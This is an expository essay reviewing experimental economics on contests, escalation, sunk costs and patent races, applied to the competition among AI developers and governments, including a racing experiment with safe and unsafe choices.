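One more unit of spending raises the chance of winning by *Y*/(*x* + *Y*)², so it is worth *V* × *Y*/(*x* + *Y*)². A risk-neutral player, who cares only about average profit, keeps adding money until the next unit brings in exactly what it costs:

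*V* × *Y*/(*x* + *Y*)² = 1.

If all *n* players are alike, they all spend the same amount, and each faces rivals who spend *Y* = (*n* − 1)*x*. Putting this into the condition gives

*x* = (*n* − 1)*V*/*n*².

This is the only Nash equilibrium of the game. With a prize of 100, each player in a two-player contest spends 25, for a total of 50, and has an expected profit of 25. In a four-player contest, each spends 18.75, for a total of 75, and has an expected profit of 6.25.

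Even these perfectly calculating players waste money. If each had spent 1, they would still have had an even chance of winning, and each could have expected 49 instead of 25. But if one spends 1, the other's best reply is to spend 9, which wins nine times in ten. So a race can be expensive for everyone even if nobody makes a mistake. Overbidding is whatever people spend beyond what these players would.

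### How much people overbid

In the first lottery experiment, in 1989, Millner and Pratt had pairs of people compete for $8. The equilibrium was for each person to spend $2, but participants spent $2.24 on average, 12% more than the equilibrium. Sheremeta (2013), in *Overbidding and Heterogeneous Behavior in Contest Experiments*, reviewed 30 studies of lottery contests and found statistically significant overbidding in 28 of them, at rates from 10% to 256%. The median rate was 72%.

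At that rate, two players competing for 100 would spend 43 each instead of 25. Their total of 86 would be less than the prize, and each could expect a profit of 7. Four players would spend 32.25 each, or 129 in total, and each could expect to lose 7.25. In general, total spending exceeds the prize when the overbidding rate is above 1/(*n* − 1), which is 100% for two players, 50% for three, 33% for four and 11% for ten.

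The experimental results closely match this arithmetic. Sheremeta lists average spending for 39 versions of the game, some of them from the same study. Total spending exceeded the prize in only 3 of the 18 versions with two players, by less than 3% each time, and in 17 of the 21 versions with three or more players.

Lim, Matros and Turocy varied group size in an experiment that Sheremeta includes. Each participant had 1,200 units of experimental money and competed for a prize of 1,000 units.

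| Players | Equilibrium spending, each | Actual spending, each | Overbidding rate | Total spending as a share of the prize |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 250 | 325 | 30% | 65% |
| 4 | 187.5 | 302 | 61% | 121% |
| 9 | 98.8 | 326 | 230% | 293% |

In theory, people should spend much less when they have eight rivals than when they have one, because each of them is less likely to win. The participants hardly changed their spending, so the overbidding rate rose mainly because equilibrium spending fell.

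Individual bids also vary widely around the average. *Experimental Research on Contests* (Sheremeta, 2018) describes one dataset in which almost 80% of participants spent more than the equilibrium. Bids covered most of the possible range, although every participant had the same prize, odds and budget. People who dislike risk or losses spend less. In one experiment, women spent 25% more than men, and people for whom religion was very important in daily life spent 26% less than others. Each person's bids also change from round to round, and in several studies people tended to bid more in the round after a win.

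An average overbidding rate therefore poorly predicts what any one competitor will do. An AI race has only a handful of leading companies, so a single chief executive at the top or bottom of this range could matter more than the average.

### Experience and money in hand

Most participants spend less as they play more rounds, but in the studies Sheremeta reviews, average spending typically stays above the equilibrium to the end. In a 60-round experiment by Fallucchi and colleagues, telling people how much their rivals had spent reduced overbidding.

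AI developers may not compete for the same prize repeatedly, so it matters how people play the first time. In *Overbidding and Heterogeneous Behavior in Contest Experiments*, Chowdhury and Marini (2023) reanalyzed the 39 averages Sheremeta had used and estimated that the overbidding rate is about 45 percentage points higher in games played once than in repeated games with changing opponents. Sheremeta had found no clear difference, and Chowdhury and Marini found one after adding a measure of each country's ethnic, linguistic and religious diversity. They warn that their method falls short of good practice for combining studies, partly because it gives small and large experiments equal weight. All 30 studies took place in five Western countries (the United States, Britain, Germany, the Netherlands and Italy).

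People's budgets also affect their bids. When Sheremeta had groups of four compete for a prize of 120, the equilibrium bid was 22.5. Participants with a budget of 60 bid 29.3 on average, while those with 40 bid 21.0. The smaller budget still allowed the equilibrium bid but ruled out bids above 40. Chowdhury and Marini's estimates across studies imply that overbidding rises with the budget until people hold roughly 1.4 times the value of the prize, then falls. One interpretation is that people with plenty of money care less about winning more.

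Price and Sheremeta found that participants bid less when they had earned their budget than when the experimenter had given it to them. They also bid less when they received the money a little at a time instead of all at once.

### Where overbidding is weak or absent

Chowdhury and colleagues report that overbidding occurs regularly in lottery contests and in all-pay auctions with more than two players. It doesn't appear reliably in two-player all-pay auctions or in rank-order tournaments. In the first tournament experiment, by Bull, Schotter and Weigelt in 1987, average effort was close to the prediction.

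The good result for two-player all-pay auctions is less reassuring than it sounds, because the predicted bids are so high. In equilibrium the players have to bid unpredictably, since a rival could beat any fixed bid by bidding a little more. If the prize is 100 and my rival is equally likely to bid any amount from 0 to 100, a bid of 30 wins 30% of the time and earns 30 on average, which is exactly what it costs. Every other bid up to 100 also breaks even, so I have no reason to prefer one to another. If I choose at random in the same way, neither does my rival. Each of us then spends 50 on average, so our combined spending averages 100, the full value of the prize.

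Two rational players in an all-pay auction make no profit on average. *The Incidence of Overdissipation in Rent Seeking Contests* shows that they together spend more than the prize in half of all plays, and that this share falls only to 44% as the number of players grows without limit. For a prize of 100, two players in a lottery contest who overbid by 72% spend 86 in total, while two players in an all-pay auction who don't overbid spend 100 on average.

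The average is also a poor guide to how individuals bid in these auctions, because bids cluster at the low and high ends, with some participants bidding almost nothing and others close to the maximum.

Tournaments are different because luck and rising costs both discourage extra effort. Suppose an extra hour of work raises a salesperson's chance of a 100-dollar bonus by one percentage point. That hour is worth a dollar, so they should stop once the next hour would cost them more than that. If luck matters more, the hour adds less to their chances, and they should stop earlier. An experiment by Chowdhury, Sheremeta and Turocy suggests that rising costs help keep people near the equilibrium. In a lottery-style game, spending came closest to the equilibrium prediction when each extra unit cost more than the last and the players divided the prize in proportion to their spending.

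### Why people overbid

One explanation for overbidding is that people enjoy winning. Sheremeta tested this by having participants play 30 rounds in groups of four for a prize of 120, then asking them to bid for a prize of 0, even though they would still have to pay their bids. More than 40% bid anyway. Those who bid more for the prize of 0 also tended to bid more for money, with a correlation of 0.31, and later experiments have found the same.

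If winning is worth an extra *w* to a player, the equilibrium bid becomes (*n* − 1)(*V* + *w*)/*n*². To produce overbidding of 72%, *w* would have to be 72% of the prize, which seems like a lot for beating a stranger in a laboratory. A fixed *w* would also raise bids by the same percentage in groups of two and groups of nine, which doesn't match the results of Lim and colleagues' experiment. Bids for the worthless prize may not measure the pleasure of winning either, as Sheremeta acknowledges. Some people may have bid because an experimenter asked them for a bid, and others because they were confused, which would also explain their high bids for real prizes.

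Confusion is another explanation for overbidding. In a standard model of mistakes, people choose higher-paying options a bit more often but sometimes choose worse ones. At the extreme, they bid any amount within their budget at random, which explains why budgets matter. Random bids would average 30 with a budget of 60 and 20 with a budget of 40, close to the 29.3 and 21.0 that Sheremeta observed. Random bidding also explains one of the two studies without overbidding. Participants competed for 72 and could bid at most 20. The equilibrium bid was 13.5, random bids would have averaged 10, and the actual average was 9.4.

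Mistakes are easy to make in a lottery contest because they cost little and are hard to notice. Suppose two players compete for a prize of 100 and one spends 25. If the other spends 43 instead of 25, they win 63% of the time instead of 50%, but earn about 5 less per round on average. Players readily notice the extra wins but can miss the lower average profit, because luck makes profits vary so much from round to round.

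Wrong guesses about rivals' spending are a less promising explanation for overbidding. In a two-player lottery, the best reply to a rival who spends 25 is also 25, and the best reply to any other amount is lower. Against someone who spends 43, for example, it is about 22.6. With more players, a wrong guess can justify a bid above the equilibrium, but no guess can justify spending more than a quarter of the prize. Players in the groups of nine in Lim and colleagues' experiment spent an average of 326 on a prize of 1,000. So in a lottery contest, expecting a rival to spend heavily is a bad reason to spend heavily, at least for someone who cares only about profit.

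Many people also care about how they do compared with others. In the same example, if a player raises their spending from 25 to 35, their own expected profit falls by only 1.67, but the rival's falls by 8.33. Someone who wants to finish ahead of the rival will find this worthwhile. If each of two players values a loss to the other at a fraction *s* of an equal gain to themselves, they should each spend 25 × (1 + *s*). An *s* of 0.72 would produce the median overbidding rate. If *s* is 1, each spends 50, and their combined spending equals the prize.

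Mago and colleagues fitted a model with both motives to their participants' choices and estimated that 51% gained something from winning itself and 67% cared about their relative position. In another experiment, overbidding fell when participants played against computers whose bids they knew. This supports the idea that people want to beat other people, although knowing the bids also makes it easier to work out the best bid.

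Of the three motives, concern for relative position seems the most relevant to the rivalry between the United States and China. It works much like enmity in *Racing to the Precipice*, the 2013 model of teams competing to build AI. Two governments that each regard the other's gain as their own loss would spend heavily even if they understood the odds perfectly, and experience wouldn't lead them to stop.

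Impulsiveness is a more recent explanation for overbidding. In *Impulsive Behavior in Competition*, Sheremeta (2018) ran an eight-part experiment to compare the explanations in the same people. He found support for all the existing ones, but also a strong link between overbidding and scores on the Cognitive Reflection Test, a short set of puzzles with tempting wrong answers. He suggests that impulsiveness may be one of the most important causes of overbidding. But impulsiveness can't be randomly assigned, so the link could partly reflect how well people understood the game.

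*Contests with money and time* describes all-pay auctions in which people bid either money or extra minutes they would have to wait in the laboratory if they lost. They overbid in both kinds of auction and made losses on average. People who scored better on puzzles made better decisions about money, but not about time, which weakens the case for impulsiveness as a general explanation of overbidding.

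In 2013, Sheremeta thought overconfidence probably added to overbidding as well. A recent theoretical paper, *Overconfidence in Tullock Contests* (2025), argues that its effect depends on the number of players. If everyone believes that their own spending counts double, four players competing for a prize of 100 each spend 24 instead of 18.75. Two players each spend about 22 instead of the usual 25, because they feel so sure of winning that more spending seems pointless. Two overconfident superpowers might therefore spend less on a race of this kind than two realistic ones, while four overconfident companies would spend more than four realistic ones.

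### What makes people spend less

Several changes to the game reduce spending. When Cason and colleagues let two competitors talk to each other, they usually agreed to spend close to nothing. In experiments by Kimbrough and Sheremeta, one player could offer the other a payment to avoid the contest, and participants learned to settle this way even without a binding contract. Other participants often agreed to flip a coin for the prize, even when one side was stronger or the result was not binding. People also bid less after seeing photographs of their opponents.

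These results are evidence against the idea that rivals can't hold back even when doing so would help them all. They contrast with the treaties in Intelligence Rising, which players usually negotiated too late and often broke. But the pacts in these experiments were between two volunteers and covered one number, with a few dollars at stake. An AI agreement would have to cover research that each side can hide, and breaking it might be worth a great deal.

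Deciding with someone else also helps. Sheremeta and Zhang found that pairs who chose a bid together spent 25% less than individuals and earned more. This is a point in favor of boards and cabinets, but it doesn't carry over to teams whose members each contribute their own money toward a common victory. Sheremeta reports that overbidding is even greater between teams than between individuals, possibly because people are generous to their own side and hostile to the other.

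### Which contest an AI race resembles

The predictions for these experiments depend on how spending determines the winner. For two rivals and a prize worth 100 to each, they are as follows.

| Contest | Equilibrium spending | What participants do |
|---|---|---|
| Lottery | 25 each | Usually spend more, and vary widely |
| All-pay auction | Anything from 0 to 100, averaging 50 each | Close to the prediction on average, with many very low and very high bids |
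| Rank-order tournament | Depends on luck and on how fast costs rise | Close to the prediction on average |
| Prize shared in proportion to spending | 25 each | Closer to the prediction than in a lottery |

An AI race is most like an all-pay auction if computing power decides who finishes first and the winner takes everything. Some players in RAND's Two Moonshots held a view close to the second condition, that the first country to build AGI would gain a lasting advantage. A race is more like a lottery if it depends on research breakthroughs that a smaller laboratory might make first. If rivals can copy one another within months and several companies sell similar products, it is more like a contest for a shared prize. Different parts of the competition may fit different models, with companies dividing a market while their governments worry about a single decisive lead.

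The choice of the power *r* in the formula matters more than the overbidding does. Two rivals competing for 100 should each spend 25 when *r* is 1 and 50 when *r* is 2. That doubles spending, whereas people in the median experiment spent 72% more than the equilibrium amount. Knowing the overbidding rate doesn't help a forecaster much if they don't know whether *r* is 1 or 2.

The model in *Racing to the Precipice* has the structure of a rank-order tournament, in which capability plays the role of luck and cutting safety plays the role of effort. People in tournament experiments choose, on average, roughly the effort that the equilibrium predicts, so those experiments give no reason to expect more corner-cutting than the model predicts. The comparison is loose, because tournament participants pay for effort with their own money, while a team that cuts safety in the model raises the risk of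 disaster for everyone.

The number of rivals is also uncertain, since the AI race is commonly described both as a race between two governments and as a race among five companies. The lottery experiments suggest that total spending will probably stay below the value of the prize with two rivals and will exceed it with five.

### Directions and levels

People spend more than contest theory predicts, but they usually respond to changes in the way it predicts. Sheremeta lists the main effects that experiments have confirmed. Total spending rises with the size of the prize and the number of contestants. It falls when luck matters more. It also falls when one player is much stronger than the other, because the weaker one gets discouraged and the stronger one can then relax.

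So the experiments provide reasonable support for statements about direction, such as "a belief that AGI is worth more will increase spending on the race" or "spending will be heaviest when the rivals are close together", but little support for statements about how many dollars a rival will spend. The theory's predictions about direction have exceptions too. In contests between teams, larger groups tend to win more often even when the theory predicts that free-riding will hold them back.

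Recent work supports the discouragement effect even when contestants start out equal. In *Feedback in Dynamic Contests* (2025), people bid in two stages and could learn something about the first before bidding in the second. About 10% of the time, a person's two bids added up to more than the prize, which no rational player would do. But people who bid nothing were also much more common than predicted. The same kind of contest can lead some people to overbid recklessly and others to drop out, and experiments with several stages examine how that happens.

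Companies and interest groups seem to spend little on lobbying compared with the value of the favors they seek, a long-standing puzzle called the "Tullock paradox". Dickson offers a way to reconcile this with overspending in experiments. People value each extra dollar less as they get richer, so they may spend a larger share of a prize's value competing for a small prize than for a huge one. If that is right, a contest for $8 could greatly exaggerate the share of a trillion-dollar prize that rivals would spend competing for it.

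Nobody can measure overbidding in a real AI race, because nobody knows how much the competitors value the prize. A company that spends 43 is bidding 72% above the equilibrium amount if it values the prize at 100, but exactly the equilibrium amount if it values the prize at 172. When a chief executive announces an enormous investment, outsiders can't tell whether the company is overbidding or values the prize that highly.

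### Heavy spending and unsafe spending

Contest theorists call spending wasteful because, in the simplest model, it only changes who gets a prize of fixed size. But Sheremeta notes that society may want more spending in research and patent races than the competitors would choose, because other people benefit from the discoveries. If two drug companies spend more than a new medicine will earn them, their shareholders lose money, but patients may get the medicine sooner. Spending on AI has similar benefits, though it also brings forward any dangers that come with more capable systems. Whether overbidding in an AI race is bad therefore depends on what the spending produces.

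Overbidding becomes a safety problem only if money or attention for the race comes out of safety work. A company can spend 72% more and put part of the increase into testing its models. Sheremeta's participants with 60 to spend should have kept 37.5 and actually kept 30.7. If the money they kept had been their safety budget, overbidding would have cut it by 18%. But they were keeping that money for themselves, and people might protect a safety budget either more or less carefully than their own money.

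A player who falls far behind in a contest usually spends less, which is known as the discouragement effect. This makes it risky to use spending as a proxy for safety choices, because most contest experiments don't offer a cheaper and more dangerous way to catch up, which the same player might take.

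## Escalation and staged-race experiments

In most contest experiments, people choose how much to spend before they know who is ahead. But rivals in an AI race can watch one another and decide again every few months whether to speed up, carry on or drop out. Two groups of experiments study such repeated decisions, and their results seem to conflict. People in escalation experiments raise their commitment step by step and keep paying when they should stop, while players who fall behind in staged-race experiments often give up.

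### The dollar auction

*The Dollar Auction game* (Shubik, 1971) describes a party game that illustrates escalation. Players bid for a one-dollar bill, and the highest bidder gets the dollar, but the second-highest bidder also has to pay their bid and gets nothing.

Conversable Economist's blog post *Martin Shubik's Dollar Auction Game* (2011) shows why bidders may offer more than a dollar for a dollar. Suppose Ann has bid 95 cents and Bob has bid a dollar. If Ann stops, she loses 95 cents. If she bids $1.05 and Bob stops, she pays $1.05 for a dollar and loses only 5 cents. But Bob then has the same reason to keep bidding that Ann had.

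Ann's argument depends on Bob stopping. If he bids again and she then quits, she loses $1.05 instead of 95 cents. By bidding, she risks another 10 cents for a chance to win a dollar, which is worth it if Bob is more than 10% likely to stop. The 95 cents doesn't affect this calculation because she has to pay it either way, so the calculation would be the same if she had bid $4.95 and Bob $5. Two people can therefore bid far more than a dollar even if neither makes a mistake at any step.

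This kind of escalation should still be rare among careful players. If the first bid is 5 cents and each player then drops out at one turn in ten, the two pay a total of 95 cents on average, and more than three dollars in about 4% of auctions. Shubik reported that totals of three to five dollars were not uncommon. Ødegaard and Zheng (2017) proved in *Multilateral Deescalation in the Dollar Auction* that the expected total in every equilibrium is at most the value of the prize, contrary to Shubik's conjecture that equilibrium play could bring in more. If people on average pay more than the prize is worth, they are not playing an equilibrium.

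Shubik's evidence was only his experience of the game, though, and he advised playing it with a large crowd at a party "when spirits are high". The psychologist Allan Teger ran the auction under more controlled conditions and described the results in *Too Much Invested to Quit* (1980). Bids in his auctions also often exceeded the value of the prize. Bidders tended to say that they first wanted the money, then wanted to limit their losses, and finally wanted to beat the other person. A bidder with that last motive has no natural stopping point, because the prize hardly matters.

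The number of bidders may also matter. Ødegaard and Zheng found equilibria in which two bidders fight until they have wasted everything they could have gained. They also found equilibria that leave everyone better off, in which a third bidder stays in and repeatedly jumps from last place to first. A third strong competitor might therefore make an AI race less ruinous, but the result assumes ideal players, and Ødegaard and Zheng didn't test it on people.

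The auction exaggerates how much the runner-up in an AI race loses. The auction's runner-up gets nothing for its money, while an AI company that comes second still has data centers, trained staff and a product to sell. The company's losses are therefore smaller, and it has less need to recover them by winning.

### Staying with a failing choice

A sunk cost is money already spent that can't be recovered. People should ignore sunk costs when deciding what to do next, but many don't. A man who has paid for a bad film may sit through it to avoid wasting the ticket, although leaving would cost him nothing more.

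In *Knee-Deep in the Big Muddy* (1976), Barry Staw tested whether people stick with a failing investment partly because they chose it. He gave 240 business students a case about a company with two main divisions. Some students decided which division should get $10 million for research, while others read that a previous manager had decided. Staw then told them that the chosen division had done either well or badly, and asked them to divide another $20 million between the two. Students who had made the first choice and seen it fail gave that division about $13 million on average. The other three groups gave it between $8 million and $9.5 million.

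Later research supports the general effect but suggests it is less dramatic. *Cleaning Up the Big Muddy* (Sleesman et al., 2012) pooled decades of experiments and found that both personal responsibility and sunk costs tend to increase further commitment. In a large replication project, Klein and colleagues (2014) asked more than 6,000 people to imagine having a ticket to a football game on a freezing day. Those who imagined having paid for it were slightly more inclined to go than those who imagined getting it free.

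Sunk costs are also easy to confuse with being nearly done, because a project that has used most of its budget is usually close to completion. Conlon and Garland (1993) varied the two separately and found that people's willingness to continue depended mainly on how close the project was to completion, and much less on how much money had gone into it. Similarly, a company that has spent $50 billion and believes AGI is a year away may keep going because it thinks AGI is close, rather than because of the money it has spent. If so, evidence that AGI was further off would slow it down, but the same evidence would not slow a company trying to justify its past spending.

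Staw's students and the people with football tickets weren't competing against anyone. Their answers support the idea that executives will defend their own earlier decisions, but can't show that competition causes this.

### Why falling behind discourages people

A simple staged race is a best-of-three match, in which the first player to win two battles takes the prize. Suppose the prize is worth 100 and each battle is a lottery contest. Working backward from the last battle gives the equilibrium.

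If each player has won one battle, the third is an ordinary lottery for 100. Each spends 25 and can expect a profit of 25.

In the second battle, one player is ahead. The leader gets 100 for winning it and a tie worth 25 for losing it, so winning is worth 75. The laggard gets the tie for winning and nothing for losing, so winning is worth only 25. In equilibrium the leader spends about 14 and the laggard about 5, which gives the laggard a one-in-four chance of winning the battle.

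The laggard in a staged race has the ability and budget to compete, but holds back in the second battle because winning it only leads to a further battle, where they would spend another 25 on the same prize. This is the discouragement effect. In the first battle, when the players are level, each spends about 16.

According to Sheremeta, experiments on such matches generally confirm the direction of the effect. Mago and colleagues found that people put in less effort the further one player was ahead of the other, and more when the prize was larger or when winning a single battle brought its own reward. An AI race offers many such intermediate rewards, because each new model can earn money even if a rival reaches AGI first, and these rewards give a lagging developer a reason to keep competing.

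A war of attrition tests persistence more directly. Both sides keep losing resources until one quits, and the other wins. Oprea, Wilson and Zillante (2013) had participants run firms in a market too small to support them all, to see which would leave. Firms with a cost advantage tended to outlast the others, as theory predicts.

Ann and Bob also pay to outlast each other, but neither has an advantage, so neither has a reason to expect to give in first. Two AI developers with similar money and talent are more like Ann and Bob, while a developer with half its rival's computing power is more like the high-cost firm.

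### Patent races in the laboratory

In a patent race, companies spend on research round after round, and the first to finish gets the whole prize. Daniel Zizzo's *Racing with uncertainty* (2001; journal version 2002) tested Harris and Vickers's well-known model of such races, in which research has an uncertain outcome, and found only limited support for it. Leaders invested more than followers only when the followers were far behind, and the race didn't turn into a monopoly as the gap widened. Tied players did invest more as they neared the end, but people generally invested more the further they had progressed, which the model doesn't explain.

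*Understanding Perpetual R and D Races* (Breitmoser, Tan and Zizzo, 2008) examined races that go on indefinitely and offer several prizes. In theory, a small change in the rules decides whether rivals keep competing or one becomes an entrenched leader. Players were far less sensitive to the rules than the theory predicts. In most versions, one player tended to become an entrenched leader, and investment was highest when the rivals were close. Players' dislike of losing to someone else explained little of this pattern. The version published in 2010 showed that the pattern was explained well by a model of mistakes that can also account for overbidding.

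*Dynamic Patent Races with Absorptive Capacity* (Kassab and Xie, 2025) gives the most detailed figures on players giving up. In the experiment, 94 volunteers ran 470 races in pairs. A player needed 16 points of knowledge to win a prize of 20, worth five Canadian dollars. In each round, a player could invest nothing, pay 0.2 for one point, or pay 0.8 for two. If both invested, each gained an extra point by learning from the other. Both could see everything their rival had done.

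In equilibrium, two players who start level both invest heavily, share the prize and earn 5.2 each. If one starts two points ahead out of 16, the other should quit at once, and the leader should invest at the low rate until the finish and earn 17.2.

Players who started ahead did win, alone or jointly, about 95% of the time. But those who were slightly behind often refused to quit:

| Points behind at the start of a round | Invested nothing | Invested at the low rate | Invested at the high rate |
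|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 21% | 18% | 61% |
| 3 | 33% | 21% | 47% |
| 4 | 53% | 16% | 31% |

Leaders who were two points ahead still invested at the high rate 73% of the time. When both players invest at that rate, the laggard pays 0.8 a round and stays two points behind. Players who were five or more points behind invested nothing 94% of the time. Behavior moved closer to the theory in the second half of each session, so some of the chasing was probably due to inexperience.

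The 94% figure is weaker evidence than it looks. No race started with a gap of more than four points, so players could fall five behind only during the race. A player who gives up when two points behind will soon be five behind, and will then be counted as discouraged by a five-point gap. The figures for large gaps therefore mix the effect of the gap with the behavior of players who had already given up.

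Aghion, Bechtold and colleagues (2014), in *The Causal Effects of Competition on Innovation*, avoided this problem by assigning starting positions at random and analyzing only the first decision in each game. Their 86 volunteers played in pairs and could spend 24 points for a 20% chance of moving up one technological step, or 150 points for a 50% chance. The player in front earned 200 points a round, and the player behind earned nothing. Players who were level earned 100 points each in the version with weak competition and nothing in the version with strong competition.

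Under strong competition, only a lead paid anything, so players who were level invested 28% to 35% more. Players who were behind invested less, because catching up would only bring them a tie. They cut their investment by 20% when each game had a 10% chance of ending after every round, and by 42% when that chance was 80%. The cut was smaller in games likely to last longer because players could hope to catch up first and overtake later.

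If AI companies with equally good models have to sell them almost at cost, the leading group should race harder and the companies behind it should be discouraged. A belief that the race will end soon should discourage them even more.

### When people quit and when they chase

These results conflict less than they seem to. People give up when they can see that they are far behind and that catching up will take many expensive steps. They try to catch up when the gap is small, when one more payment might be enough, or when they have come to care about beating the other person.

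How a player can catch up matters as much as the size of the gap. In the patent race of Kassab and Xie, a player who is behind has to catch up point by point. Hudja, Roberson and Rosokha (2022), in *Public Leaderboard Feedback in Sampling Competition*, studied a contest in which one lucky try can take a player from last place to first. Contestants could pay for another attempt in each period, and the best single attempt won. With a public leaderboard, the player who was behind tried more often than the leader.

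The reason is clearest in the last period. Suppose the prize is 100, an attempt costs 10, and only one attempt in five would beat the leader's score. If the leader stands still, an attempt gives the follower a 20% chance of the prize, worth 20, so the follower should pay. The leader benefits from another attempt only if the follower's attempt beats the old score, so trying again raises the leader's chance of winning by just two percentage points, which isn't worth 10. If the score is so high that only one attempt in 20 would beat it, the follower should stop too. Hudja and colleagues found in their experiment that leaders tried less than followers, and that everybody tried less as the leader's score rose.

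Whether a lagging AI company keeps racing may thus depend on what it thinks the next advance requires. It may give up if it thinks it needs a larger data center, because it would have to catch up step by step, but if it needs a research idea that a small team might find, another attempt can look worthwhile however far behind it is.

Seeing a rival's progress can increase or reduce effort. Hudja and colleagues show that in a contest with a fixed and fairly near end date, a public leaderboard can lead to less effort and a worse winning result than keeping scores private. Followers could see from the leaderboard whether the lead was within reach. So publishing the results of AI models on shared tests might intensify competition among companies with similar scores while persuading the weaker ones to quit. In the dollar auction, by contrast, both bidders can see that they are always one bid from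 the lead, so neither learns from the score that they should stop.

Sunk costs seem to matter less than closeness, but they can matter. Hudja and colleagues used a separate task to measure how much sunk costs swayed each participant. In four-player contests, participants swayed by sunk costs made more attempts when they were behind. In two-player contests, the measure didn't predict behavior. This correlation between two laboratory tasks is weak evidence that past spending makes people keep competing, and it doesn't support that idea for two-way races.

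Agreements also seem to depend on the players' positions in the race. In a patent-race experiment by Silipo, which Kassab and Xie summarize, players could choose to research jointly. Those who started level were more likely to cooperate than those who started apart, but they stopped cooperating as they approached the finish. The pattern resembles Intelligence Rising, where players sometimes paused early on but never delayed the final deployment. Silipo's players had no facilitator, no story about AI and nobody playing a reckless chief executive, so role-play alone is less likely to explain the pattern. An AI agreement would have the best chance while the parties are about level and the prize is still distant.

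### Trying harder and gambling

As in single contests, the player who is behind in these races can only pay more, pay the same or stop, and has no cheap but dangerous way to catch up.

A hockey team that is one goal down in the last minute often replaces its goalkeeper with an extra attacker. The players may already be skating as hard as they can, but the swap makes them somewhat more likely to score and much more likely to concede. This is a good trade because losing by two is hardly worse than losing by one.

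The same reasoning can lead someone who would give up in a contest of effort to take a risk instead. Suppose the prize is again 100 and an honest attempt to catch up costs 30 and works 20% of the time. It loses 10 on average, so the laggard should quit. Now suppose skipping the safety tests costs 5 and works 15% of the time, but carries a 10% risk of an accident in which the laggard loses 20 and everyone else loses 200. On average, the laggard gains 15 − 5 − 2 = 8 by skipping the tests, while everyone else loses 20.

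The discouragement effect is therefore no reason to expect a trailing AI developer to act safely. It predicts that the developer will invest less in catching up when that is expensive, but being behind can also make a gamble that needs little investment more attractive. A developer that is far behind may still decline the gamble if it expects to survive in second place or would bear most of the damage itself. To find out what people do, an experimenter has to offer them the dangerous shortcut, as Fernández Domingos and Han did.

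## A behavioral experiment on safe and unsafe AI development

Fernández Domingos and Han gave participants the option of a dangerous shortcut, which the patent races lacked. According to the title of their July 2026 preprint, falling behind drives people to take it.

### The rules of the race

Fernández Domingos and Han recruited 471 people through the online research-recruitment service Prolific. Of these, 340 finished, and the main analysis covers 338. Their average age was 28, and 44% were South African. Each participant first chose one of six gambles, ranging from a certain payment to a very risky one, to measure their appetite for risk. The software then paired participants at random, and each ran a company competing for "technological supremacy", with no mention of AI in the instructions.

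In every round, both players chose Safe or Unsafe at the same time. Safe moved a company forward one step and Unsafe moved it 1.5 steps. The choices also earned points:

- Two Safe players got 1 point each.
- Two Unsafe players got 2 points each.
- If the choices differed, the Unsafe player got 2.4 and the Safe player 0.6.

Unsafe therefore paid 1.4 points more than Safe whatever the rival did.

After the fifth round, each round had a 20% chance of being the last, so a race lasted nine rounds on average. The company with more steps won 100 points, worth £2, and tied companies got 50 each. The winner, or both players after a tie, then risked a setback that would wipe out all their earnings from the race. The chance of a setback was the share of rounds in which the player had chosen Unsafe, multiplied by a maximum risk of 10%, 60% or 90%, depending on the group. With a maximum of 60%, someone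 who chose Unsafe in three of nine rounds had a 20% chance. The loser kept their round earnings and faced no setback.

Fernández Domingos and Han report that winners tended to choose Unsafe more than losers. The rules guarantee this within each pair, because both players complete the same number of rounds, so whoever chooses Unsafe more often wins.

### Which choice pays

If each player picks one option and keeps it for nine rounds, two Always Safe players tie and earn 50 + 9 × 1 = 59 points each. When an Always Safe player meets an Always Unsafe one, the safe player loses and earns 9 × 0.6 = 5.4, while the unsafe player earns 100 + 9 × 2.4 = 121.6 if there is no setback. Two Always Unsafe players tie and earn 50 + 9 × 2 = 68 each, also if there is no setback. The supplement to the preprint applies the full setback risk to tied players, so the expected values of both 121.6 and 68 fall by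 10%, 60% or 90%, depending on the risk.

| Own strategy, rival's strategy | Maximum risk 10% | Maximum risk 60% | Maximum risk 90% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always Safe, Always Safe | 59 | 59 | 59 |
| Always Unsafe, Always Safe | 109.4 | 48.6 | 12.2 |
| Always Safe, Always Unsafe | 5.4 | 5.4 | 5.4 |
| Always Unsafe, Always Unsafe | 61.2 | 27.2 | 6.8 |

When the maximum risk is 10%, Always Unsafe is the better reply to either strategy, and two reckless players earn slightly more than two careful ones, so there is no dilemma. At 60% and 90%, each strategy is the better reply to itself, so mutual safety and mutual recklessness are both Nash equilibria, as in the two-country model by Abraham and colleagues when racing carries a high cost. With only these two strategies, mutual safety is an equilibrium when the maximum risk is above about 51%, and mutual recklessness is one when it is below about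 92%.

Real players can also react to each other, so Fernández Domingos and Han consider two strategies that copy the rival's previous choice. Conditionally Safe starts with Safe, and Conditionally Antisocial Safe starts with Unsafe.

Always Safe is no longer an equilibrium once players can use the second copier. Against an Always Safe rival, the copier gains half a step in the first round, plays Safe from then on and wins by that margin. Even with a maximum risk of 90%, one Unsafe choice in nine rounds carries only a 10% chance of a setback. The copier's expected payoff is 0.9 × 110.4 = 99.4 points, compared with 59 from a tie.

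If a player opens with Unsafe, a Conditionally Safe rival responds with Unsafe and draws level, after which the two take turns choosing Unsafe. Averaged over the possible lengths of the race, opening with Unsafe earns about 62 points when the maximum risk is 60% and about 47 when it is 90%, compared with 59 for staying Safe. A player therefore does slightly better by abandoning mutual caution at 60% but worse at 90%.

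Conditionally Safe also does better than Always Unsafe against an Always Unsafe rival when the maximum risk is 90%, the highest level. A Conditionally Safe player plays Safe once and Unsafe afterwards, which leaves them half a step behind for the rest of the game. They therefore never face a setback and earn 0.6 + 8 × 2 = 16.6 points, compared with 6.8 for playing Unsafe from the start. When the maximum risk is 60%, playing Unsafe from the start earns 27.2 points and is the better choice.

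With all four strategies available, then, the equilibrium is Unsafe play at 10% and 60% and Safe play at 90%.

### What the participants did

Before collecting data, Fernández Domingos and Han predicted that people would choose Safe more often when the maximum risk was 90% than when it was 60%. The data did not support this. From the second round on, participants chose Unsafe 56.4% of the time when the maximum risk was 90% and 55.8% of the time when it was 60%. A participant in the 90% group who chose Unsafe at that average rate and won had about a 51% chance of losing everything. Fernández Domingos and Han also predicted that people's taste for risk would affect how often they chose Unsafe, especially in the 90% group, but the gambles people chose did not predict their choices in the race.

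This result is far from the equilibrium theory's prediction that people switch from Unsafe to Safe between those two risk levels. But each participant played only one race and might have responded more to the risk after a few setbacks.

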